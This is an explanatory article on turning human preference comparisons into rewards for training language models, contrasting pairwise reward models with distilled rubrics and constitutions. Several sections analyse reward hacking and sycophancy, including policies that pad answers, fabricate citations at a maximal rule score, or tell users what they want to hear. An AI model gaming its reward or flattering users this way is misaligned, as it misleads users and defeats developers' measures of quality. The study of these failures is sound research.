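# Training on Rules Distilled from Preferences Compared with Training on the Raw Comparisons

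## Two ways to turn comparisons into a reward

To build an AI assistant, developers first train a language model to continue text and to imitate good answers. In a later stage, the model produces answers, a scoring function grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the *reward*, and the model being trained is the *policy*. No program can compute how good an answer to an everyday question is, so developers derive the reward from human judgments, most often from comparisons. A *comparison* records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator preferred.

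A developer can turn a set of comparisons into a reward in two ways. The first is to fit a model directly to the comparisons so that it gives each response a single score (a *pairwise reward model*). The second is to compress the comparisons into written criteria (*distilled rules*) and have a language model, the *judge*, decide whether a response satisfies them. These rules can take the form of a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria, often weighted and often specific to one prompt; a *checklist*, which is a rubric of yes/no items; or a *constitution*, which is a short list of general rules meant for every prompt. The choice matters because training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward favors, including responses it favors by mistake.

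### One comparison, scored by a fitted model

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics clear up a cold faster and asks whether to get some. Response A explains that colds come from viruses and antibiotics act on bacteria, then recommends rest, fluids and a doctor's visit if the symptoms last beyond ten days. Response B praises the user for acting early and agrees that antibiotics are a smart idea. Both are short. The annotator picks A. (The pair is an invention for illustration, as are the scores below.)

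A pairwise reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer on top that puts out one number. What ties that number to annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard version. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

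$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices probable. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

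averaged over all comparisons.

Say the model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is about 0.69. The loss is about 0.37 if the annotator picks A and about 1.17 if the annotator picks B. The gradient on the scores is also more than twice as large if the annotator picks B (0.69 rather than 0.31), because its size equals the probability the model gave to the response the annotator did not pick.

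The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and the same loss, so a raw score of 1.2 doesn't measure how good a response is in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects.

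The labels are noisy, too. The labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may also reward confidence in a wrong answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues accounted for some of this noise in the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, however large the gap between the options. That assumption would lower the prediction for the antibiotics pair from 0.69 to 0.67. Christiano and colleagues also counted ties as half a vote for each side and dropped pairs that the labeler could not compare.

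The label doesn't record the annotator's reason, which may have been the correct virology, the practical advice, or a dislike of flattery. Training fits some mixture of these reasons using many other pairs, and where the data contain no pairs that distinguish them, many mixtures fit equally well.

### The same comparison, turned into rules

In the rule route, a language model reads a labeled pair and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "prefer the response that corrects a false belief in the question". Because the model works pair by pair, a large dataset yields many near-duplicates, which the developer merges. A judge then applies the remaining rules to labeled pairs, and the developer keeps those that lead the judge to the annotators' choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps and ends with a short constitution. The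 testing step measures *reconstruction accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons whose original label the rules recover, and *coverage*, the share of comparisons to which a rule applies.

Other methods rearrange the steps. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with generated images as well as text, tests rubrics before merging them. A model writes one rubric per pair, a verifier checks that the rubric recovers the label, and a model then combines the rubrics that pass into a single hierarchical rubric. *OpenRubrics* (2025) keeps its rubrics specific to each prompt and sorts the criteria into "hard rules", which restate explicit requirements in the prompt, and "principles", which cover broader qualities such as sound reasoning.

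In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) add a step in which the model lists how the preferred response differs from the rejected one, with supporting passages from the text, before it writes criteria. They did this to avoid padding the rubrics with unnecessary criteria. Most examples in an existing rubric dataset had seven or more criteria, and when they deleted a few at random and retrained, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points.

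All of these filters check a rule against the label, which may be wrong. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* calls its verifier a weak safeguard against errors by the model that writes the rubrics. The verifier does not protect against errors by the annotator, because if the annotator had picked Response B, a rule in favor of agreeing with the user would have passed.

Suppose the process has left four rules, and the judge applies them to the antibiotics pair.

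| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a false belief in the question | yes | no |
| Says what to do about the symptoms | yes | no |
| Sounds warm and encouraging | no | yes |
| Stays under 80 words | yes | yes |
| Rules satisfied | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Response A wins, 3 to 2, and the rules have recovered the annotator's label. But counting is only one possible *combining step*, the procedure that turns separate verdicts into one decision or score. The general form in Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is a weighted sum,

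$$r_{\mathcal{R}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the judge's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Give the warmth rule a weight of 3 and leave the others at 1, and Response B wins by 4 to 3, although the judge has not changed a single verdict.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, question the common practice of adding up points. They use a model from the statistics of exams to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, and they treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. Their policy scored 1.7 points higher on average across four test sets than one trained with a standard algorithm. Some methods compute no sum. Liu and colleagues show the judge both responses with the rubric and ask which response wins, so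 the judge weighs the criteria internally and nobody can inspect the weights.

The two routes are more similar than they look. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) writes the rubric reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores. If a developer fits those weights to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, the result is again a pairwise reward model, but its only inputs are verdicts on rules. In the example, both responses satisfy the fourth rule, so the fit would depend only on the other three. A network that reads the raw text can pick up any regularity that predicts annotators' choices, including ones nobody has noticed, whereas a rule-based reward can draw only on what the rules mention and how the judge reads them.

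### From a reward to a trained policy

Either reward can fill the same slot in training. In reinforcement learning the policy $\pi$ samples responses, the reward scores them, and the algorithm maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are widely used algorithms for optimizing this objective.

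Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy that maximizes the expression above determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so that term cancels, and the policy can learn from pairs directly through the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

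In the original version of DPO, annotators supply the preference pairs and there is no separate reward model. Rules can also supply the pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) samples two responses per instruction and scores both on a weighted checklist. It keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item, then runs DPO with the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

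### Where the rules come from

Researchers use "rubric" and "constitution" both for rules distilled from labeled comparisons and for rules that come from elsewhere, including many well-known ones. This causes a lot of confusion about what the evidence supports.

People wrote the rules for Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue agent. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) settled on 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements, after consulting the literature on harmful language and an in-house legal expert. Human raters judged whether conversations broke a given rule, and the researchers trained a rule model on those judgments and used it alongside ordinary preference reward models.

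In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten principles, which they admit they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. A language model compared responses using these principles, and its choices became training data for a preference model. This is the reverse of distillation, which derives rules from comparisons. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) also start from rules that people wrote, as does the reinforcement-learning experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), which uses about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt.

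In other systems a language model writes the rubric for each prompt without seeing any annotator's preference. The checklists in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* come from the instruction and a few sample responses of varying quality. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model uses a question and a reference answer to write weighted criteria with labels that run from "Essential" to "Pitfall".

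Many of the results cited on "rubrics against reward models" concern human-written or prompt-generated rules, so they are only indirect evidence about distillation. In the checklist experiment, for example, the policy trained with checklists improved on all five benchmarks, which no rival method managed, though one of the two reward models beat it by a large margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. But both reward models were off-the-shelf and fitted to other data, and they had 27 and 8 billion parameters, while the checklist judge had 72 billion. The result favors that checklist system over those reward models on most of the tests. It doesn't show whether a developer who already has a set of comparisons should compress them into rules, because the checklists weren't made from comparisons. A direct test has to use the same comparisons throughout and change only how they are turned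 into a reward.

Some methods have features of both approaches. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a generator writes each rubric from the prompt alone, but it is rewarded during training when a judge using the rubric prefers the same response as the annotator. The comparisons therefore shape the rules through the generator's weights, and nobody can trace a given rule to specific pairs. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) starts with human-written rubrics and adds criteria from comparisons of responses that appear during training. This improves results by up to 8 percentage points over the human-written rubrics alone.

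### A short history

Christiano and colleagues brought learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using contractors' comparisons of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the move to language: choices among four completions in 2019, pairwise comparisons of summaries in 2020, and general question answering in 2022. Later in 2022, Sparrow and Constitutional AI added written rules to the training process. Rubrics come from educational measurement, and according to Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, language-model researchers used them mainly for evaluation until 2023. Work on extracting rules from existing preference data began in earnest in 2024, when Findeis and colleagues first released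 their method, and the per-prompt versions followed in 2025 and 2026.

### Four outcomes to judge

Reconstruction accuracy alone is not enough to judge the two routes, because a reward can match the labels it came from and still train a bad policy. Generalization and reward hacking also matter. Generalization is whether the reward still ranks responses correctly on prompts and writing styles that the comparisons did not include. Reward hacking happens when the training reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. For example, a policy trained on the four rules above might learn to add advice about symptoms to every reply, whether or not the user is ill.

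Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, as Response B does, and here the annotators may be the cause. Correctability is how easily a developer can find and change a fault in the reward, and how reliably the change has the intended effect. If the reward favors Response B, a developer with rules can look for the warmth rule and lower its weight. A developer with a pairwise reward model would usually relabel or add comparisons and fit the model again. Lowering the weight is quicker, but only experiments can show whether it changes the trained policy as the developer intended.

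## What theory says is lost and kept when preferences become rules

Distilling comparisons into rules means choosing a reward from a much smaller set of candidates. Results from statistics and economics about this kind of choice predict where training on rules and training on raw comparisons should each go wrong.

### Two classes of reward function

A pairwise reward model can be any function of a prompt and a response that a large neural network can compute. A rule-based reward, in its simplest form, is a weighted sum of $K$ verdicts, where $K$ may be five or twenty. Findeis and colleagues include this limit in their definition of the task, which is to find the constitution that leads the judge to agree with the most labels without exceeding a maximum number of rules.

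Let $L(r)$ be the average loss of reward $r$ on new comparisons. Let $r^*$ be the best reward of any kind, $r_F$ the best one in the class $F$ that the developer searches, and $\hat r$ the one the developer ends up with. Then

$$L(\hat r) - L(r^*) = \underbrace{L(r_F) - L(r^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(\hat r) - L(r_F)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Approximation error occurs when the class doesn't contain the right answer. If annotators like jokes in a wedding toast but dislike them in a condolence letter, and no short list of rules captures the difference, more data won't help. Estimation error comes from having too little data to find the best member of the class. If the preferred responses in a few hundred comparisons happen to contain more semicolons, a flexible model can learn to reward semicolons.

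A lemma in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows how estimation error depends on the size of the class of candidate reward functions. Suppose the class has $N$ members, one of them is correct, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the developer picks the member that makes $n$ comparison labels most probable, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average squared error in the score differences on those comparisons is at most $2e\log(N/\delta)/n$. For lists of five equally weighted rules, each up to 15 tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\log N$ is about 860. For a network with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, it is about 89 billion. This ratio exaggerates the difference in how many comparisons the two need, because reward models start from pretrained language models and need far fewer than their parameter counts imply, but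 the rule lists still need fewer.

Estimation error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but approximation error does not, so rules should do better with little data and the network with a lot. In an invented example where the total error after $n$ comparisons is $0.05 + 10/n$ for rules and $0.01 + 1000/n$ for the network, the network overtakes at about 25,000 comparisons. The real crossover depends on the task. Findeis and colleagues found that their constitutions beat a fine-tuned reward model when data were scarce, and they acknowledge that a reward model with extensive data might do better. An earlier simulation, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), is consistent with this. A simulated user compared mushrooms with six features and also told the learner which features mattered. The extra information helped most when only one feature mattered.

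### The judge is part of the reward

The short rule "Corrects a false belief in the question" works on the antibiotics example only because the judge learned in pretraining that viruses cause colds. The reward after distillation therefore depends on the list, the judge and the judge's prompt, and changing the judge changes the reward even if the list stays the same. Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy" and non-unique compression, and they note that the judge has room for interpretation wherever the rules are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

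This makes the rule class richer than the rules' length suggests, which lowers approximation error. It also adds error that collecting more comparisons does not reduce, because the judge's misconceptions predate the comparisons.

Even an accurate judge can change the rules' effective weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) explains that a judge can correctly separate satisfied from unsatisfied criteria but leave a wider gap between the scores on some criteria than on others. For example, it might give polite responses 0.9 and impolite ones 0.2, but accurate responses 0.6 and inaccurate ones 0.5. If the two rules have equal written weights, satisfying the politeness rule then raises the reward seven times as much as satisfying the accuracy rule.

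### When context reverses a criterion

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. According to *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), many comparisons, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments. In one of the paper's examples, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

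Suppose clinicians want technical terms and patients want plain words. The list has one criterion for technical terms, with weight $w_1$, and another for whether the asker is a clinician, with weight $w_2$.

| Who asks | Reply | Additive score | Annotators' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Plain | $0$ | preferred |
| Patient | Technical | $w_1$ | |
| Clinician | Plain | $w_2$ | |
| Clinician | Technical | $w_1 + w_2$ | preferred |

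The patient's case requires $w_1 < 0$. The clinician's case requires $w_1 + w_2 > w_2$, so $w_1 > 0$. No weights satisfy both. The criterion about who is asking adds the same amount to both replies, so it cancels, as any prompt-only term does in the Bradley–Terry formula. A network that reads the prompt and the response together can fit both cases if the prompt reveals who is asking.

A developer can repair the list with a conditional rule that calls for technical terms for clinicians and plain words for everyone else, but that rule is hard to extract from the data. A language model that reads one pair at a time may write "prefer plain language" after a patient's question and "prefer technical language" after a clinician's. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, both rules are wrong as often as they are right, and a filter based on reconstruction drops both. The constitution then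 omits the preference even though the annotators were consistent. Any condition that does survive uses some of the list's limited space.

Pitis and colleagues split the error along these lines. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two responses in context $c$, $\hat\Delta_c$ the model's estimate, and $\hat c$ the context that the model infers. The error is at most

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

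The left-hand term is the error the model would make if it knew the context, and the right-hand term is the error added by guessing the context wrong. A more specific context makes the preference easier to predict but is harder to guess. At the extreme, the context names the preferred response, so prediction is trivial but inferring the context is as hard as writing the answer. To test the left-hand term, they built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference flips under some alternative context. The models of the time did better with added context but sometimes failed to fully account for it, so a judge may also neglect the condition in a carefully written rule.

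Additive lists can fail even where nothing reverses. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a response that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this "compensation", meaning that easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. Near-duplicate rules cause a related problem because they count the same quality several times. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an error bound that falls with each added rule that tends to agree with the annotators, provided the rules are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the step that combines them has to correct for it.

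More flexible ways of combining criterion scores fix some of this. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming a linear sum can significantly affect rankings, and offers a method that fits any function that never falls when a criterion score rises. Such a function can represent diminishing returns, but not the case of the clinician and the patient, where the same criterion must sometimes raise the score and sometimes lower it. A theorem in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* has a similar limit. It shows that the expected total of rubric points rises with the quality of a response, but it assumes that every criterion reflects one underlying quality and is more likely to be met as that quality improves.

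### What a filter keeps and what it discards

Testing candidate rules against labels should remove rules that fit only a few odd comparisons. In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, two candidates might be "prefer the reply that agrees with the user" and a precise safety rule.

| | Agree with the user | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to which it applies | 400 | 40 |
| Right | 232 (58%) | 38 (95%) |
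| Wrong | 168 | 2 |
| Net gain (right minus wrong) | 64 | 36 |
| Coverage | 40% | 4% |

By default, the filter of Findeis and colleagues drops rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the data and ranks the rest by net gain. It keeps the rule that favors agreement and discards the safety rule. The safety rule would still rank lower without the coverage threshold, because net gain equals the number of pairs × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1), and a rule with ten times the coverage ranks higher even if it is much less accurate.

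The filter removes idiosyncratic noise. If one annotator hates semicolons and decided 15 of the 1,000 pairs on that basis, a rule about semicolons covers only 1.5% of the data and is dropped. But a coverage threshold also drops rules about important concerns that come up just as rarely.

Widespread bias survives when preferences become rules, and more data of the same kind makes it look better supported. With 1,000 pairs, a worthless rule that applies to 400 of them has an expected net gain of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. If the developer tests 400 such rules independently, the luckiest will score about 60, so the agreement rule barely stands out from luck. With 10,000 pairs, the agreement rule's expected net gain is 640, while the luckiest worthless rule reaches about 190. The extra data correctly confirm that annotators lean toward agreement, but they also give the developer strong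 statistical support for a rule that favors sycophancy.

The same distinction matters during training. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which deals with coding agents, shows that separate rubric errors tend to average out over a large batch, but errors that keep pushing the policy in the same wrong direction remain however large the batch is.

Fitting directly to the comparisons doesn't remove the bias either. If the verdicts on these two rules are the only inputs to a Bradley–Terry model, and the rules never apply to the same pair, the fitted weights are the log odds, which are $\log(232/168) \approx 0.32$ for agreement and $\log(38/2) \approx 2.94$ for safety. The fit keeps both rules and gives safety about nine times the weight, so the safety rule was lost because of the selection procedure, and writing preferences as rules did not require that loss. An unweighted vote is worse because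 it counts a 58% tendency as much as a 95% one. Still, a weight of 0.32 is enough to teach the policy to agree with users whenever nothing else in the reward opposes it.

### What pairwise fitting recovers when its formula is wrong

Real preferences needn't obey the Bradley–Terry formula, with its single score for each response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the fit produces when they don't. Let $\omega$ be the true probability that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. Up to constants, the training loss equals

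$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often annotators compared them. The fit therefore finds the closest preferences that single scores can express, and it cares most about the commonest comparisons.

For example, suppose annotators' preferences form a cycle in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If A–B and B–C comparisons are each nine times as common as C–A comparisons, the fit ranks A above B above C and predicts that annotators will choose A over C about 77% of the time, when they actually choose C 70% of the time. More data in the same proportions does not correct this error.

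Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic data. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the formula held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it didn't. They also say the formula is appropriate when the winning and losing responses to a given prompt arise independently of each other. A dataset whose good responses are edited versions of its bad ones may violate this condition.

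The choice of pairs matters on real data too. Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple scoring layer on 10,000 comparisons from each of several datasets and tested each layer on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy, while training on HH-RLHF, where safety comparisons are prominent, gave 74%. They attributed part of the gap to how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test.

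A weighted sum of rule verdicts also gives each response one score, so it can't represent a cycle either. A judge that reads both responses side by side can, although cyclical preferences are awkward to optimize. The assumption that preferences can be measured and reduced to a single function comes from much older work in economics and control theory, according to Lambert and colleagues. Distillation relies on the same assumption whenever it combines rule verdicts into a score.

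### Annotators with hidden differences

Pairs may also come from people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income or the instructions that the annotator received. They prove that, with unlimited data and uniformly random pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule. The Borda count of response $a$ is the average probability that it beats another response:

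$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b).$$

This counts how often people prefer something and largely ignores how much they care. Their example is whether a college-admissions assistant with mostly well-off users should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. The average benefit is $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units per user, so the assistant should mention the grant. But four in five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to reward leaving it out.

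Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the fit does rank responses by average benefit. Roughly, the hidden differences must add the same kind of random variation to every response. They also prove that no deterministic method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons alone. This result also applies to distilled rules. In the example, "leave out information about financial aid" would be right in 80% of the relevant pairs and would pass the filter. But somebody who knows about low-income students could see the rule in the list and object, using information that the comparisons don't contain.

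They tested the effect on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to break an assistant's safeguards. The model trained on helpfulness data did so 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness data 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. Training on harmlessness data alone is no solution, because that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness (49.5% accuracy). When the model trained on both predicted a range of scores for each response and the low end was used, its rate fell to 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points, to 66.2%. For rules, the natural remedy is to add the missing context as a condition, as with the clinician and the patient, but this works only if the prompt or some other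 record reveals the context.

### Hackable proxies and unlisted qualities

All of these errors matter more once a policy trains against the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy, which is the reward used in training. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

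$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This definition is very easy to meet. Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 1, so its only flaw is that it doesn't distinguish the good response from the excellent one. A policy that gives the worst response half the time and the best response the other half has a true average of 1.5 and a proxy average of 0.5. Switching to the middle response every time doubles the proxy average to 1 but lowers the true average to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can mix its actions freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies as equal.

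By this standard, practically every learned reward is hackable, whether it is a network or a list of rules, so the definition doesn't distinguish between them. The paper that introduced it calls it "arguably too strict" and notes that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a starting policy, and it counts as hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy.

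Rule scores often have a maximum, and they can't distinguish between responses that reach it. A common version, described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A response that satisfies every positive rule and incurs no penalty scores 1, the maximum. If no rule covers invented citations, two such responses both score 1 even when one cites real sources and the other fabricates them, so the reward favors neither. Only the KL penalty keeps an unlisted quality like this near its starting level.

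An unlisted quality gets worse if it competes with the listed ones, and otherwise changes in no particular direction. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) assumes that all the qualities a person values draw on a shared resource, and that the proxy rises with each quality it lists. It proves that if optimization converges, every unlisted quality ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could raise the proxy by moving some of the resource from that quality to a listed one. In the paper's example, a content feed has four qualities, and the squares of their levels can sum to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with each quality at 5. Optimizing only two of them raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

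Length is a limited resource. If a list of rules caps the response at 80 words and rewards three other items, a caveat about when antibiotics *are* necessary uses words and adds nothing to the score. The damage is limited because the score has a maximum, so once the policy satisfies every rule, it gains nothing more by dropping the caveat. A pairwise reward model's score usually has no maximum, so the policy may always be able to find more reward, including in strange responses unlike any that annotators saw. The reward model may also reward useful qualities that nobody thought to list, though the developer can't easily check which ones.

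Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the argument to any evaluation, including reward models and rule checks, that covers fewer qualities than people care about. A policy in their model has a fixed amount of effort. If the true weight of a quality is $w_i$ and the evaluation gives it weight $r_i$, the policy acts as though the weight were $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$, where $\lambda$ measures how far the evaluation drives its behavior. If the evaluation omits a quality, $r_i$ is zero and the policy puts too little effort into it. The model treats sycophancy as the result of too much weight on user satisfaction, since $r_i$ exceeds $w_i$ for that quality if annotators can't tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth. Their claim that this makes hacking inevitable depends on the model's assumptions, and the size of the effect in real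 training runs is an empirical question.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by changing the proxy periodically as neglected qualities decline. Adding a rule to a list is easy, but someone must first notice the decline. They can't see it in the rule score, because a policy can keep a perfect score while every quality the rules omit gets worse.

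## How well written rules reproduce the original choices

If a constitution captures what annotators wanted, a judge given that constitution should predict their choices on new pairs. Most of the evidence on distilled rules comes from this test, partly because it doesn't require training a policy. The scores are hard to interpret because a judge would agree with many of the labels even without the rules.

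### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis and colleagues treat distillation as an optimization problem. Let $p_o$ be the original labels, $c$ a constitution, and $p_M(c)$ the labels that a language model $M$ produces when it follows $c$. The goal is

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n,$$

where agreement is the percentage of labels that match and $n$ is the maximum number of rules (usually five in their experiments). Nobody can search every possible list of sentences, so their algorithm, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), approximates the answer in five steps.

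1. A language model reads one labeled pair at a time and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. It does this with two prompts, one of which asks only for bad traits, because a single prompt rarely produced rules of both kinds.
2. An embedding model turns each rule into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the rules whose vectors are close together.
3. The program picks one rule at random from each group and discards the others.
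4. For every remaining rule and every training pair, a judge decides whether the rule favors the first response, the second, or neither.
5. The program drops rules that don't help to recover the labels. It then applies the 10% coverage threshold, ranks the remaining rules by net gain and keeps the top $n$.

To score the finished constitution, a judge reads it alongside two responses and picks one of the responses. The prompt tells the judge to follow the rules where they apply and to choose at random where they don't, but nothing checks that those choices are random.

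Agreement depends heavily on the last two steps. When Findeis and colleagues skipped them and sampled rules at random from the clusters, agreement fell from 84% to 31% on one synthetic dataset and from 66% to 41% on one set of human labels. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that the first step often produces rules that fit only one pair, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). Later steps can discard such a rule but can't rewrite it. Henneking and Beger changed the prompt to ask for more general rules and picked the most central rule in each cluster instead of a random one. On pairs from UltraFeedback with a clear gap in quality, these changes raised reconstruction accuracy from 71.2% to 73.8%.

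### Ordinary labels and flipped labels

Findeis and colleagues began with synthetic data, for which they knew the right answer. They built three datasets, each with 30 pairs based on three rules. The first used arbitrary tastes, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The second used rules that language models already tend to follow, which were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third was the second with its labels flipped. They then took human labels from AlpacaEval's 648 pairs, each judged by four annotators, and made a flipped version of those too.

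The table gives agreement with the labels. The judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo for the synthetic data and GPT-4o for AlpacaEval.

| Labels | Judge without rules | Judge with constitution | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% | 100% |
| Synthetic, ordinary | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Synthetic, flipped | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary (65 training pairs) | 73% | 68% | 69% |
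| AlpacaEval, flipped (65 training pairs) | 27% | 66% | 38% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped (324 training pairs) | 34% | 61% | 50% |

The synthetic tests reuse the training pairs, so the reward model's perfect scores there show only that it can memorize 30 examples. The AlpacaEval tests use new pairs.

On AlpacaEval's ordinary labels, GPT-4o scored slightly worse with the constitution (68%) than without it (73%), so the 68% can't be attributed to the rules. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judge focuses on the short list of rules even where it would otherwise have drawn finer distinctions.

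Flipping the labels takes away this advantage, because the judge's habits now lead it to the wrong answer. Agreement rose from 27% without rules to 66% with them, so the constitution did carry information from the training pairs to the test pairs, though perhaps not very much. Reversing every choice the judge made without rules gave 72%, so a developer who knew only that the labels were backwards could have beaten the constitution. Findeis and colleagues hypothesize that a few rules against the judge's habits may lead it to behave in the opposite way in general, even on pairs that the rules don't cover, which would fit this result.

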